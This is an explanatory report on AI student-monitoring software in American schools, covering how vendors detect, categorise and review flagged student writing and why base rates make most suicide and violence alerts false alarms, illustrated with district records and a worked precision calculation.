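# False alarms, mission creep and value specification in AI systems that flag children at risk

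## What student safety monitoring is and how schools came to use it

Student activity monitoring software scans what students write, search for or view on school accounts and devices, and links what it finds to a named student. School districts in the United States buy it from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, mainly to learn early that a child may be suicidal, planning violence or suffering abuse. The software marks items that look dangerous with a flag. A flag sent to a school, a parent or a police officer is called an alert.

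In Vancouver, Washington, a sophomore at an arts school wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. Gaggle's monitoring software raised an alert, and the student ended up in the principal's office. The student was glad the school was being careful but thought the response was "a bit much". The Hechinger Report reported the case in 2025 with The Associated Press and The Seattle Times, after the district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The same software had alerted Vancouver staff when one student asked a search engine "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" and when another threatened suicide in an email. In the year to October 2024, alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in the district, about a tenth of the total, and about one in four at the arts school. Staff defend even the false alarms. One counsellor said an alert is a chance to meet a student for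 the first time.

### Monitoring and its neighbours

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell student safety monitoring to American schools, using procurement records and product directories. Its inclusion criteria make a good working definition of the service. A company had to monitor students' social media, private communications or browsing, and it had to generate and save alerts under individual students' names. Four other companies were excluded because they didn't meet the second condition. Of the 14, twelve scan private communications such as emails and documents, eleven track searches and website visits, and seven monitor social media.

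Monitoring is often tied to a student's school account rather than to a school laptop. Gaggle, for example, connects to Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. *Beyond the Classroom*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, points out that it therefore also reaches a student's own phone or computer once the student logs in there.

News stories tend to confuse student safety monitoring with several related products. Web filtering blocks certain pages but doesn't necessarily report which child tried to open them. Classroom screen viewing lets a teacher see pupils' screens live, and lock or blank them, to keep a lesson on track. The teacher does the monitoring, and only during class. Vendors often sell these products together with safety monitoring. The trade-directory entry *GoGuardian* lists a filter (GoGuardian Admin), a classroom tool (GoGuardian Teacher) and an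 alert product for self-harm and violence (GoGuardian Beacon). Senso, a vendor with customers in 30 countries, divides its platform similarly.

Parental phone apps do much the same scanning as school monitoring, but a parent chooses the app and receives the alerts. Bark gives schools a basic service for free and sells a fuller version aimed at parents. Camera-based gun detection monitors a place for an object. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) discusses it alongside listening devices in school bathrooms. Dropout prediction uses records the school already holds, such as grades and attendance, to estimate which students will leave early. It can be wrong about a child in the same ways as a suicide alert, but it doesn't read the child's private writing.

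### Why schools bought it

The early products monitored public social media posts. In September 2013 the school district of Glendale, California, hired the firm Geo Listening to follow the social media of 13,000 middle and high school students. In *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024) count this among the first publicised cases. They also cite purchasing records showing that six districts bought such services in 2013 and 63 in 2018, with more than three million students between them.

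School laptops then gave the software far more to read. A district that issues the device and runs the account can open essays, drafts, searches and chats that students wouldn't post publicly. The pandemic made such devices nearly universal. Brendan Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the main federal subsidy for school internet access. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), he says that nearly 100 percent of public schools provide devices to students who need them, up from 23 percent in the 2019–20 school year. The FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) cites an industry estimate that even in kindergarten to second grade, 76 percent of classrooms have a device for every child.

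Laptops made monitoring possible, but schools adopted it mostly out of fear of suicide and shootings. Suicide is one of the leading causes of death among young people, and the American Academy of Pediatrics says some schools adopted these tools because of it. Burke and colleagues point to the rise in both youth suicide and school gun violence. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, paid Gaggle more than $162,000, and that district documents mentioned student mental health and "crisis management". Liability was also a factor. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told reporters that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat on a school device.

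The shortage of counsellors also makes monitoring software attractive to schools. An IT coordinator in Sunnyside, Washington, says in a testimonial on GoGuardian's product page that school mental health staff have "enormous caseloads" and cannot watch every student. The software's price adds to its appeal. Vancouver's latest Gaggle contract cost $328,036 for three school years, which The Hechinger Report equates with the cost of one extra counsellor. For a district of roughly 22,000 students, that is about $5 per student per year, and no counsellor could read that many accounts. But someone has to act on the alerts, and Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study of these tools for the research organisation RAND, told the same reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

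Schools probably adopted monitoring more readily because the adults who make the decision tend to like the idea. In October 2019 Burke and colleagues asked 529 people how far they supported social media monitoring in schools, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. Parents and teachers averaged 4.9 and administrators 4.8. Young adults aged 18 to 22, who had been school students most recently, averaged 3.8. The sample came from commercial web panels and included only 41 administrators, so the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap between the young adults and everyone else was statistically clear. Government grants were sometimes available to pay for monitoring, and six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied explain on their websites how to apply for them.

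### How many students

Nobody publishes a reliable count. What exists is mostly the companies' own figures, and they need some care.

Gaggle covers roughly 1,500 districts and 6 million students, according to The Hechinger Report (2025). Gaggle (2021) had already told US senators that it served "over 1,500" districts, so either it has added few districts since then or the figures are too rounded to show the growth. The volume of alerts is better documented. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) counts 482,203 incidents sent to districts in the 2024–25 school year. This does not establish that alerts have doubled from the 235,000 that the company reported to the senators, because the older figure covers suspected suicide and violence, while the newer one consists mostly of a broad class that Gaggle calls "questionable content".

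GoGuardian's numbers are larger and harder to interpret. A US Senate investigation found that more than 7,000 schools or districts used its surveillance products in 2021. By July 2026, GoGuardian (2026) claimed 25 million students, half of all American schoolchildren, in "more than 10,000 schools". That is up to 2,500 students per school, several times the size of an ordinary American one, so some of the schools counted are presumably whole districts. More importantly, the 25 million includes everyone who uses the company's filter, classroom tools or lesson software. For Beacon, the product that sends safety alerts, GoGuardian (2025) claims only "millions".

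Securly's recent figures cover a newer source of text, students' conversations with AI chatbots. *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (Securly, 2026) covers 1,454 districts in 39 states. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that, in an earlier batch of nearly 1.2 million interactions, Securly flagged roughly 1 in 50 as a possible sign of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. That is about 24,000 flags in under three months from chatbot use alone.

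Adding up the companies' student counts would count some children two or three times. The Marana district in Arizona runs Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly at once, and every student there must have a school-managed Google account, even if the family turns down the laptop. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes the lawsuit that followed when a school there suspended a boy over a joke threat he had typed into a draft email at home and never sent.

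Surveys of teachers avoid the double counting, but they combine different kinds of monitoring. In one survey, nearly 90 percent of teachers said their school tracked student activity in 2021–22, but the question covered live screen viewing as well as scanning of searches, so the figure can't be used as the share of schools with automated safety alerts. Gaggle's 6 million students are a more reliable minimum, and the true total is very likely much higher.

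### What federal law requires

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), passed in December 2000, applies to schools that take money from E-Rate, a federal programme that spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on internet access for schools and libraries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program* (2026) describes their core duty as adopting an internet safety policy and running filters that block obscene or harmful material.

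A school's policy must also include "monitoring the online activities of minors", but the Act does not define monitoring, and its meaning is disputed. Some districts take it to require detailed technical control. One told researchers that it had wanted "granular control" to comply, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues that this is a misreading and that Congress had ordinary supervision in mind. It quotes a remark made during the debate about teachers and parents looking over a student's shoulder, and adds that software able to scan messages and documents in the cloud came long after the Act.

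CDT's reading of CIPA seems stronger. It would be odd for a single undefined word from 2000 to oblige schools to buy a kind of product that barely existed. Still, the FCC states in its summary of the law that schools "must monitor", so a cautious administrator can't ignore the word, and buying software is an easy way to show that the school complies. CDT also makes the more practical point that beliefs about CIPA lead schools to buy the software, whatever the Act actually requires.

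CDT (2021) asked the FCC to distinguish "monitoring" from "tracking", and a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Congress about the issue later that year. In March 2022, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey called for a clearer definition (Senator Warren's office, 2022). In June 2026, the FCC asked the public what the phrase means and what privacy concerns it raises, with replies due by November 12, 2026.

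The other statute, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), governs who may see a school's education records. A school generally needs a parent's consent to disclose them to an outsider, but one of the exceptions lets it give identifiable student information to a contractor who does work that school staff would otherwise do. Monitoring companies can operate under that exception. Gaggle's terms make the district responsible for confirming, before it shares any data, that it has consent or that an exception applies. Hurkadli and Stewart, in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, note two further gaps: the school itself defines the "legitimate educational interest" that entitles an official to see a record, and FERPA covers the use and sharing of records but not the collection of data.

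A family may therefore never hear about the monitoring. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, has used Gaggle since 2016. Tim Reiland, a father of two students there, found out only when he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, a request the district refused.

### The vocabulary of error

Judging such a system means asking how often it is right, which can refer to several different quantities. All of them are based on four possible outcomes for a child over a period such as a school year.

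| | Child is in danger | Child is not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the child** | Correct flag (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **System does not flag the child** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The *base rate* is the share of all monitored children who are in danger (the left-hand column). It is small for the gravest dangers, such as a suicide attempt in a given month. *Sensitivity* is the share of children in danger whom the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of children not in danger (the right-hand column) whom the system flags anyway. *Precision* is the share of alerts (the top row) that are correct, which is what a counsellor who receives an alert would most like to know.

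A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. When very few children are in danger, a system that wrongly flags even a small fraction of the others can flag more safe children than there are children at risk. Most of its alerts will then be false, although it is right about nearly every child. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a low false positive rate even when most of the alerts a school receives are false.

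In a real school, staff see only the top row of the table, because a child whom the system misses produces no alert and may never come to anyone's notice. The school can therefore learn something about precision from its alerts, but nothing about sensitivity. Somebody also has to decide what "in danger" covers before anyone can fill in the table. The Vancouver student who asked why a boyfriend hits was quite possibly in danger, though perhaps not of suicide. That alert would be correct if the tool were meant to find abuse, but may well count as a false alarm if it were meant to warn of suicide.

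## How a student's words become an alert

Suppose a tenth-grader is writing a short story for English class in Google Docs and types this line: *"By the time you read this I'll be dead," Mara wrote, and slid the letter under her brother's door.* Mara is a character, and the student is in no danger. Before a counsellor hears about the line, monitoring software has to obtain the text, flag it, and assign it a category and severity. At some companies an employee then checks it, and an alert goes to whoever is on the school's contact list. The fact that Mara is fictional can be lost at any of these steps, though at some of them a person could restore it.

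O'Daffer and colleagues conducted the widest survey of how companies arrange these steps. Of the 169 candidates they found, 148 didn't claim to monitor students' messages, browsing or social media, and only 14 met all the criteria. Two people independently coded each company's website for 40 features, then discussed the results until they agreed. All 14 companies reported automated flagging. Ten said they used AI for it, and four didn't explain their method. Six reported a team of people who check the flags. Two said their own staff respond to crises, which can include calling the police.

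These counts come from the companies' websites between February and June 2024. O'Daffer and colleagues chose websites because school buyers see them, but they warn that marketing may not match practice. Their count of six companies out of 14 with human review is probably too low, and eight is likely closer. They list Gaggle and Securly among the companies without reviewers, but Gaggle (2023) had already described its review team in a product sheet, and Securly describes a team of analysts who assess alerts for its customers.

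### Getting the text

Seven of the 14 companies gain access through school accounts. Four install software on school devices, three use browser extensions (small programs that run inside the browser), and three connect directly to other companies' systems. Eight combine several methods.

With account access, the district lets the vendor retrieve documents and emails from Google or Microsoft, so the software receives whole files, whichever device the student used. GoGuardian (2026) added such a connection for Google Docs. Staff who receive an alert get a snapshot of the worrying passage and a link to the document, but the document's sharing settings still apply. A counsellor without permission to open the file presumably has only the snapshot, which may not include the paragraph that introduces Mara.

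Browser extensions and device software capture what is on the screen or what the student types, so they can collect text the student did not write. According to GoGuardian's *Understand Alert Generation*, the company's model analyses all the text on a page, including text outside the visible screen. A headline about a suicide at the bottom of a sports page could therefore contribute to an alert.

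Monitoring tools can also capture too little. Gaggle describes an alert about a message that a student had typed into an AI chat but not yet sent. Software that works this fast could pick up "By the time you read this I'll be dead" before the student has typed "Mara wrote", which would show that the line is fiction. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* promotes a new browser extension as capturing completed words more accurately and so producing fewer "noisy incidents", which suggests that the old one sometimes sent fragments.

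Schools can find it hard to learn what a product covers. Gaggle denies monitoring web browsers in one answer in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, but says in another that it monitors web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. The denial probably dates from before Gaggle launched its browser product in early 2024.

The assignment may never enter the system. Only three of the 14 companies reported monitoring Canvas, a platform where teachers can post coursework, and a teacher may have explained the task aloud.

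### Detection

The simplest detector flags any text that contains a word or phrase on a list. The word "dead" would be enough to flag Mara's letter. Gaggle illustrates the weakness of matching keywords with "Hit me with the next question" and "My mother hit me again", which both contain "hit", though only the second needs an adult's attention. Lists also miss anything nobody thought to add. Lightspeed Systems (2026) added emojis to its detection only in March 2026, with examples such as "end it" followed by a skull. Gaggle adds filters for local slang when a district reports it.

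A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label a large number of texts, and a program adjusts itself until its output matches their labels. The program can then sort new text by how closely it resembles the examples. GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works* says the company's Beacon alerts use this method, with labels from people who have experience of mental health risks. GoGuardian's *About Beacon* calls the result a "multi-class classifier", meaning that it assigns text to one of several categories. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system at Bark, a neural network trained on millions of posts that human reviewers had read.

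Classifiers can use the words around a keyword, so they should have less trouble with "hit me with the next question". They can also flag text that contains no obvious keyword, as Gaggle says its newer models do. Mara's letter is harder because it closely resembles a real suicide note. A classifier that has learned what such notes look like will reasonably flag it, and the only sign of fiction within the sentence is the phrase "Mara wrote".

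A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can take in a longer passage and answer a question about it. Since December 2023, Securly has used one to estimate whether a document in Google Drive or OneDrive is homework, and the software does not raise an alert if the model answers yes. This could work well for Mara's author, since the rest of the document looks like a school story.

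Securly reports that flags in those two services fell by 30 percent, from 9,511 in the first week of November 2023 to 6,701 in the first week of December. The drop is weak evidence of better detection, because students may have been working on different assignments in the two weeks and the company does not report how many real warnings the homework check suppressed. A suicidal student could describe their own plans in a story about a fictional character, and the check that prevents false alarms would then suppress a real warning.

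Other vendors describe their models more vaguely. Gaggle says it builds its own "proprietary machine learning models", and Lightspeed refers to "patented AI". GoGuardian said in September 2025 that it used "advanced natural language processing" on AI chats. A school couldn't tell from any of these phrases whether the product uses a large language model or something much simpler.

### Conversations with chatbots

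The vendors say much more about monitoring students' own use of language models. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) describes companies that warn schools that chatbots can endanger students and sell AI tools that scan the chats. GoGuardian announced monitoring for ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI in September 2025, and by July 2026 it claimed to cover dozens of sites. Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?* reports more than 10,000 incidents in a year from over 130 AI-related domains, although 85 percent of schools block most generative AI for most students.

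Some products record chats without scanning them for danger. Lightspeed Systems' *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It* distinguishes the company's Prompt Capture, which keeps a log for staff, from Alert, which raises flags. In August 2026, GoGuardian launched a feature that lets administrators read students' conversation histories with AI tools (GoGuardian, 2026). With such products, an adult can come across Mara's letter without any flag.

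Chats seem to produce flags at a higher rate than searches do. Securly's rate for AI interactions is 1 in 50, while Klein gives a rate of 1 in 250 for searches. Students may confide more in a chatbot. One asked for help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts. But Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the gap, noting that the company had spent many years refining its search detection and had only just begun with AI chats. Some of the difference could therefore be false alarms.

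Flags are spread unevenly across chatbots. In Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026), ChatGPT accounts for 42 percent of conversations but 81 percent of flagged prompts. Securly's own school chatbot accounts for 28 percent of conversations and under 2 percent of flagged prompts. Students may save personal matters for ChatGPT. The conversation and flag figures may also cover different schools, since flags come only from schools that also use Securly's safety product.

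Fiction is a particular problem because students use chatbots to make up stories. The documents that Vancouver accidentally released included role-play sessions with AI. If the tenth-grader pasted Mara's letter into a chatbot and asked what the brother does next, the monitoring software might have only that exchange, without the rest of the story.

### Category and severity

A flagged item next gets a category and often a level of urgency, which determine who hears about it and how fast. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* lists five categories for suicide and self-harm:

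- Active Planning, for signs that a student is preparing to harm themselves
- Suicide Ideation, for statements such as "I want to die"
- Self Harm, for a wish to injure oneself, for example by cutting
- Help & Support, for a student looking for a hotline or a support forum
- Suicide Research, for general information, perhaps for a class assignment

None of these labels is for fiction. Suicide Research comes closest, but it covers looking things up. A classifier that has to assign Mara's letter one of them might well assign Active Planning. Gaggle's 2023 product sheet does include a harmless label, "curriculum-related search", which requires no action.

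Lightspeed rates risk as low, medium, high or imminent. It treats access to a weapon, a plan, specific details and goodbye letters as signs of an imminent threat. Mara writes a goodbye letter, so on a literal reading the story qualifies for an imminent rating.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. Schools that use Beacon must receive notifications for Active Planning, but they can switch off notifications for the other four categories. GoGuardian also lets them set the sensitivity for each one. If the software files a real suicide note under Suicide Research at a school that has switched off those notifications, nobody may ever open it.

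Some products rate the student as well as the text. Four of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied offered individual "wellness" or "risk" scores. Securly compares each flagged item with the student's earlier activity and assigns a Wellness Level, from All Clear to Critical, based on the past 60 days. Lightspeed Systems uses 30 days and gives weight to what human reviewers concluded about earlier alerts. If a reviewer recognises that Mara's author was writing fiction, Lightspeed's score can reflect it. A score that leaves out reviewers' conclusions might make the student's next ambiguous sentence look worse.

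### Human review

When Gaggle's software flags an item, an employee reads the text around the flagged sentence and decides whether it is a false positive. If it looks like a real concern, a colleague examines it more closely, categorizes it and judges its urgency. Gaggle emails the school's contacts about concerns that aren't urgent and phones them about immediate threats. It calls the police to check on the child only if three attempts to reach the school have failed and the child's life appears to be in danger. By Gaggle's own count, this happens in about 0.41 percent of the incidents it reports to schools. Gaggle handles sexual images of children separately because federal law requires it to report them to a national clearinghouse.

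The first reviewer is the first person with a good chance of preventing an alert about the student who wrote Mara's story. But Gaggle says it reviews content anonymously and has no background on the student. Anonymity should reduce bias, but it also means the reviewer doesn't know that this student writes a gloomy story every month, or that another student's best friend died last week. For languages other than English, reviewers depend on a translation service, which may lose the writer's tone.

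Human review doesn't filter out every story. Lawrence Public Schools, the Kansas district that bought Gaggle, tells families that worrying words in narrative writing need no further action, but somebody still has to recognise the writing as narrative. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* claims human review for every alert, so a reviewer presumably read the Vancouver sophomore's mildly violent short story and sent it on anyway. The likely reason is that dismissing a real note could lead to a death, whereas the reviewer probably expects forwarding a story to lead only to an awkward conversation.

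At GoGuardian, company staff review only Active Planning alerts, and only for schools with the Beacon 24/7 tier. If they move an alert to a different category, GoGuardian marks it "No Escalation" and nobody phones the school. GoGuardian's *Proactive AI Detection for Student Well-being* (2026) reports more than 122,000 Active Planning alerts in 2025, of which the company escalated more than 7,000. Many of the others may have come from schools without the review service, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure false alarms. According to the same document, reviewers take an average of under three and a half minutes to receive an alert, assess it and start contacting the school. That speed is valuable if a student is in danger, but it leaves reviewers little time to read enough of the text to recognize that it is fiction.

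Lightspeed's review is optional and runs alongside its automatic emails. Unless a school has put those emails on hold, staff can receive one about Mara's letter while the reviewer is still reading it. Lightspeed's reviewers therefore often can't stop a false alarm before the school hears of it, as Gaggle's can. But when the emails go out automatically, a reviewer's mistake doesn't keep a real warning from the school.

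Sumner and colleagues' account of Bark, which uses data from 2019–20, describes the check most relevant to fiction. Reviewers of severe suicide alerts had to confirm that the danger concerned the student who wrote the text, not the other person in a conversation or a third party. A reviewer who makes this check has a good chance of noticing that the letter is about Mara's death.

### Who receives it

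The Beacon alert sent to the school contains the student's name and email address, the category, the web address, the relevant text, screenshots if available, and the browsing history from 15 minutes before to 15 minutes after the event. That history could be decisive if a student had just searched for ways to die. For the student who wrote about Mara, it might show a thesaurus and the English class page, which would help if the counsellor looks at it.

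Schools decide who receives the alerts. Beacon can route them by severity, school and time of day, and pass them to a second person if the first doesn't respond. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* recommends having at least two trained staff members on call, plus a "Last Responder" who always answers the phone. Teachers usually aren't on the list unless they have mental health training. Leaving them off is sensible for a real emergency, but it excludes the English teacher who could quickly recognize the flagged writing as an assignment.

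GoGuardian's reviewers leave it to the school to decide whether to phone parents. A Vancouver counsellor told The Hechinger Report that the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases.

At night and on weekends, none of the school contacts on the list may be reachable. O'Daffer and colleagues found two companies, Gaggle and Netsweeper, that reported contacting the police when necessary. Lightspeed now says it does so too, if a threat is imminent and no school contact answers. Linewize's *Considerations and Best Practices* suggests that districts short of staff ask local police to serve as backups. A police officer is much less likely than a counsellor to have the story's first page or to know the student.

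### Asking the student

In all these systems, the student normally learns about the alert only after an adult has received it. Alongside, a wellness app with a chatbot that schools offer to students, asks the student first. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025), co-written by people who work for the company, describes how software screens everything a student types for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. If it finds one, the chatbot tells the student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?"

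A student who answers yes picks what is happening from a short list, which includes thoughts of self-harm and fear of another person. The chatbot then asks standard questions about severity, gives the number of a crisis line and helps the student write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the school receives an email and a text message. If the student answers no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

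The question gives the student a chance to supply the missing context before the app notifies the school. But a student in danger may say no, out of shame or fear of what will follow, and then wait up to a day for someone to notice. Cohen and colleagues measured changes in students' distress, not the accuracy of this step, so their results don't show how often that happens. Alongside skips the question when a student reports thoughts of self-harm in the app's questionnaire, and immediately sends the school a notice with the student's name.

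Monitoring software could probably show the tenth-grader a similar question beside the Google Doc, such as whether Mara's letter is part of a story. Securly already detects hurtful language as students type and prompts them to reconsider before sending it. A student who had written a real note could also say it was part of a story, so someone would still need to read the document.

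## How often the alerts are wrong

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 20 are in acute danger during a given month. The software flags 80 percent of the students in danger (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of everyone else (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 16 of the 20 and misses the other four, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 students who are not in acute danger. A counsellor who follows up all of the roughly 116 alerts finds 16 students who need urgent help, a precision of about 14 percent.

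These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

A vendor can improve precision most by lowering the false positive rate, because that rate applies to almost every student. If the software caught all 20 students in danger, precision would rise only from 14 to 17 percent. If it still caught 16 but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the others, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and precision would be about 62 percent. Half the alerts would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.16 percent.

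That is harder than it sounds, because the software judges individual pieces of text, and every student produces many. According to The 74's *What Minneapolis Public Schools learned from six months of monitoring student communications* (2021), Gaggle collected more than 10 billion items in the 2020–21 school year and monitored more than 5 million students, or about 2,000 items per student. Even if only one harmless item in 100,000 led to a false alert, about 2 percent of safe students would be falsely flagged over a year, or 200 students in the imaginary district.

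### Precision depends on which danger counts

The 20 students in the example were in acute danger, but many more students have thought about suicide. About 20 percent of American high school students report having seriously considered it and 9 percent report an attempt, according to survey figures cited in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025). Suicide deaths are far rarer. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rate of 0.01 percent a year for the general population, or one person in 10,000. The table shows the results of using the imaginary software, with its 80 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false positive rate, to identify each of these groups among 10,000 students.

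| What the system is meant to detect | Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seriously considered suicide | 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 95% |
| Has attempted suicide | 9% | 720 | 91 | 89% |
| Is in acute danger this month (assumed) | 0.2% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Will die by suicide within a year | 0.01% | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |

A vendor could say that most suicide alerts are right while a critic says that nearly all of the same alerts are wrong. The vendor may count an alert as right if the student has had suicidal thoughts, while the critic may count it as right only if the student was about to act on them.

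The top two rows overstate how well the software works, though. Most students who have considered suicide probably never write about it on a school account, so no detector that reads those accounts could find 80 percent of them. A detector that found 10 percent would produce 200 correct flags and 80 false alarms, and precision would fall to 71 percent.

The base rate also changes over time. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that 22 percent of Missouri high school students said in 2021 that they had seriously considered suicide, compared with 11.7 percent of students surveyed in 2024. Some of that drop may come from differences in who answered. If the drop is real, the precision of software that finds 10 percent of these students and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would have fallen from 74 percent to 57 percent with no change to the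 software.

### What studies of suicide prediction have found

Vendors do not disclose their false alarm rates, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. The closest published evidence comes from years of medical research on predicting suicide from patients' records.

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The more trustworthy studies are cohort studies, which take a whole group of patients and count how many later come to harm. In these, the models identified about 45 percent of the people who died by suicide and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the rest. Precision, the share of flagged people who later came to the predicted harm, was 6 percent for suicide and 17 percent for self-harm, even though most of the studies concerned patients, who are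 at higher risk than the general public. Spittal and colleagues calculate that precision for predicting suicide in the general population would be no more than 0.1 percent. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate to use for screening.

Some of the studies report far better results, and two that tested models on young people in American emergency departments show why. In one, the model reached a precision of 90 percent. The researchers had deliberately gathered cases of self-harm to compare with other patients, so nearly half of the 600 children in the sample had harmed themselves. In the other, 0.7 percent of 8,366 patients aged 10 to 18 harmed themselves within a year, and the model's precision was 5 percent. The first model is somewhat better at distinguishing patients who harm themselves from those who don't, but if only 0.7 percent of its patients had harmed themselves, its precision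 would be only about 7 percent.

Differences in sample and outcome probably explain much of the disagreement between reviews, too. An earlier synthesis, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, estimates that 34 in 35 predictions of suicide are false positives, a precision of about 3 percent. The editorial *Methods and interventions to predict and tackle suicide risk* describes a review by Somé and colleagues in which the average precision was 41 percent. That review covered a range of suicide-related outcomes, many of which are presumably more common than death.

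It is unclear how far any of this applies to schools. Hospital models typically predict risk from past diagnoses and prescriptions, often a year or more ahead. School monitoring software may have a goodbye letter that the student wrote ten minutes ago, which is much stronger evidence. I therefore expect a good text detector to be more accurate than the hospital models, although scanning every student and not just patients makes its task harder in one respect. The medical studies are also poor. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias.

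### What the district records contain

The most detailed American records come from Lawrence, Kansas. Over ten months, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, according to Lurye's analysis of data obtained through a public records request. More than 200 were false alarms triggered by homework. Natasha Torkzaban, a student who later joined a lawsuit against the district, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Another student had to visit the office because of a PDF of *Romeo and Juliet*.

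Days after the district switched Gaggle on in November 2023, staff at Lawrence High School called almost an entire class of advanced photography students to the office because the software had flagged their pictures for nudity. The Budget, the school's student newspaper, reported that all the students involved denied that their photos contained any. One girl's flagged pictures showed two female students' shoulders, and a classmate said that one of the students who were called in takes only landscape photographs.

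Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from the students' school accounts, and the administrators couldn't view them to check the students' descriptions. Some students had backups on their own devices, which showed that the alarm was false. The students got their images back after months of pushback, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024). A Gaggle reviewer presumably looked at these photographs and made the same mistake as the software.

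Lawrence is also one of the few places with figures for what happens before an alert. By July 2024, Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items there. The district had acted on about 1,000 of them, and 28 were "possible student situations", Gaggle's most urgent category. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved* quotes the superintendent for these figures.

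Nationally, Gaggle's employees reviewed more than 8.7 million items in the 2024–25 school year and sent districts the 482,203 incidents mentioned earlier, or about one incident for every 18 items. The ratio is rough because one incident can include several items, but the staff judged that most of what they reviewed didn't warrant telling a school.

The Lawrence district defends Gaggle by comparing it unfairly with a keyword filter that ran at the same time. In the first few weeks, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, the filter made 546,572 detections, which a district spokesperson said were mostly false, and Gaggle made 408. But Gaggle's 260,000 flags by July work out at about 8,000 a week, so the 408 must be what was left after some sorting. Gaggle probably flagged roughly 30,000 items in those weeks,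 which is still a large improvement on half a million but nowhere near the 1,300-fold improvement that the district's figures imply.

Other districts have counted alerts without recording how many were right. Minneapolis received nearly 1,300 alerts from Gaggle in the first six months of the pandemic. The news site The 74 obtained the incident reports and found that 38 percent concerned pornography or other sexual content, 30 percent suicide and self-harm, and 18 percent violence. About 100 were for animated pornography, and one was for a fictional story that mentioned underwear. Some students deliberately typed words they expected to be flagged and added a "Hi" to whoever was reading.

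But the same reports include a document titled "goodbye" in which a student wrote "Kill me", and The 74 judged that hundreds of the incidents suggested imminent danger. Jason Matlock, the district's head of security, accepted that the threshold for an alert was low, because "the system is always going to err on the side of caution".

Vancouver's records don't contain a false alarm rate either, but about a tenth of students had an alert in a year, which puts a rough upper limit on precision. Suppose the aim is to find students who will need hospital treatment for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues estimate that 1.5 percent of the general population need it each year. If the rate were the same among Vancouver's students, and Gaggle found every one of them, they would make up only 15 percent of the students it alerted staff about. The alerts about the other 85 percent would be false alarms unless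 those students were in some other kind of trouble.

Gaggle looks for signs of violence and abuse as well as suicide. In Vancouver, it flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The Hechinger Report found many serious alerts among the documents the district accidentally released, but also an essay about the importance of consent and "a goofy chat between friends".

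At Vancouver's arts school, alerts concerned one student in four. For those alerts to be as precise as alerts across the district, the school's students would have to be in detectable danger two and a half times as often as students in the district as a whole. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the school's higher alert rate comes at least partly from the amount of fiction, poetry and personal writing that an arts school assigns.

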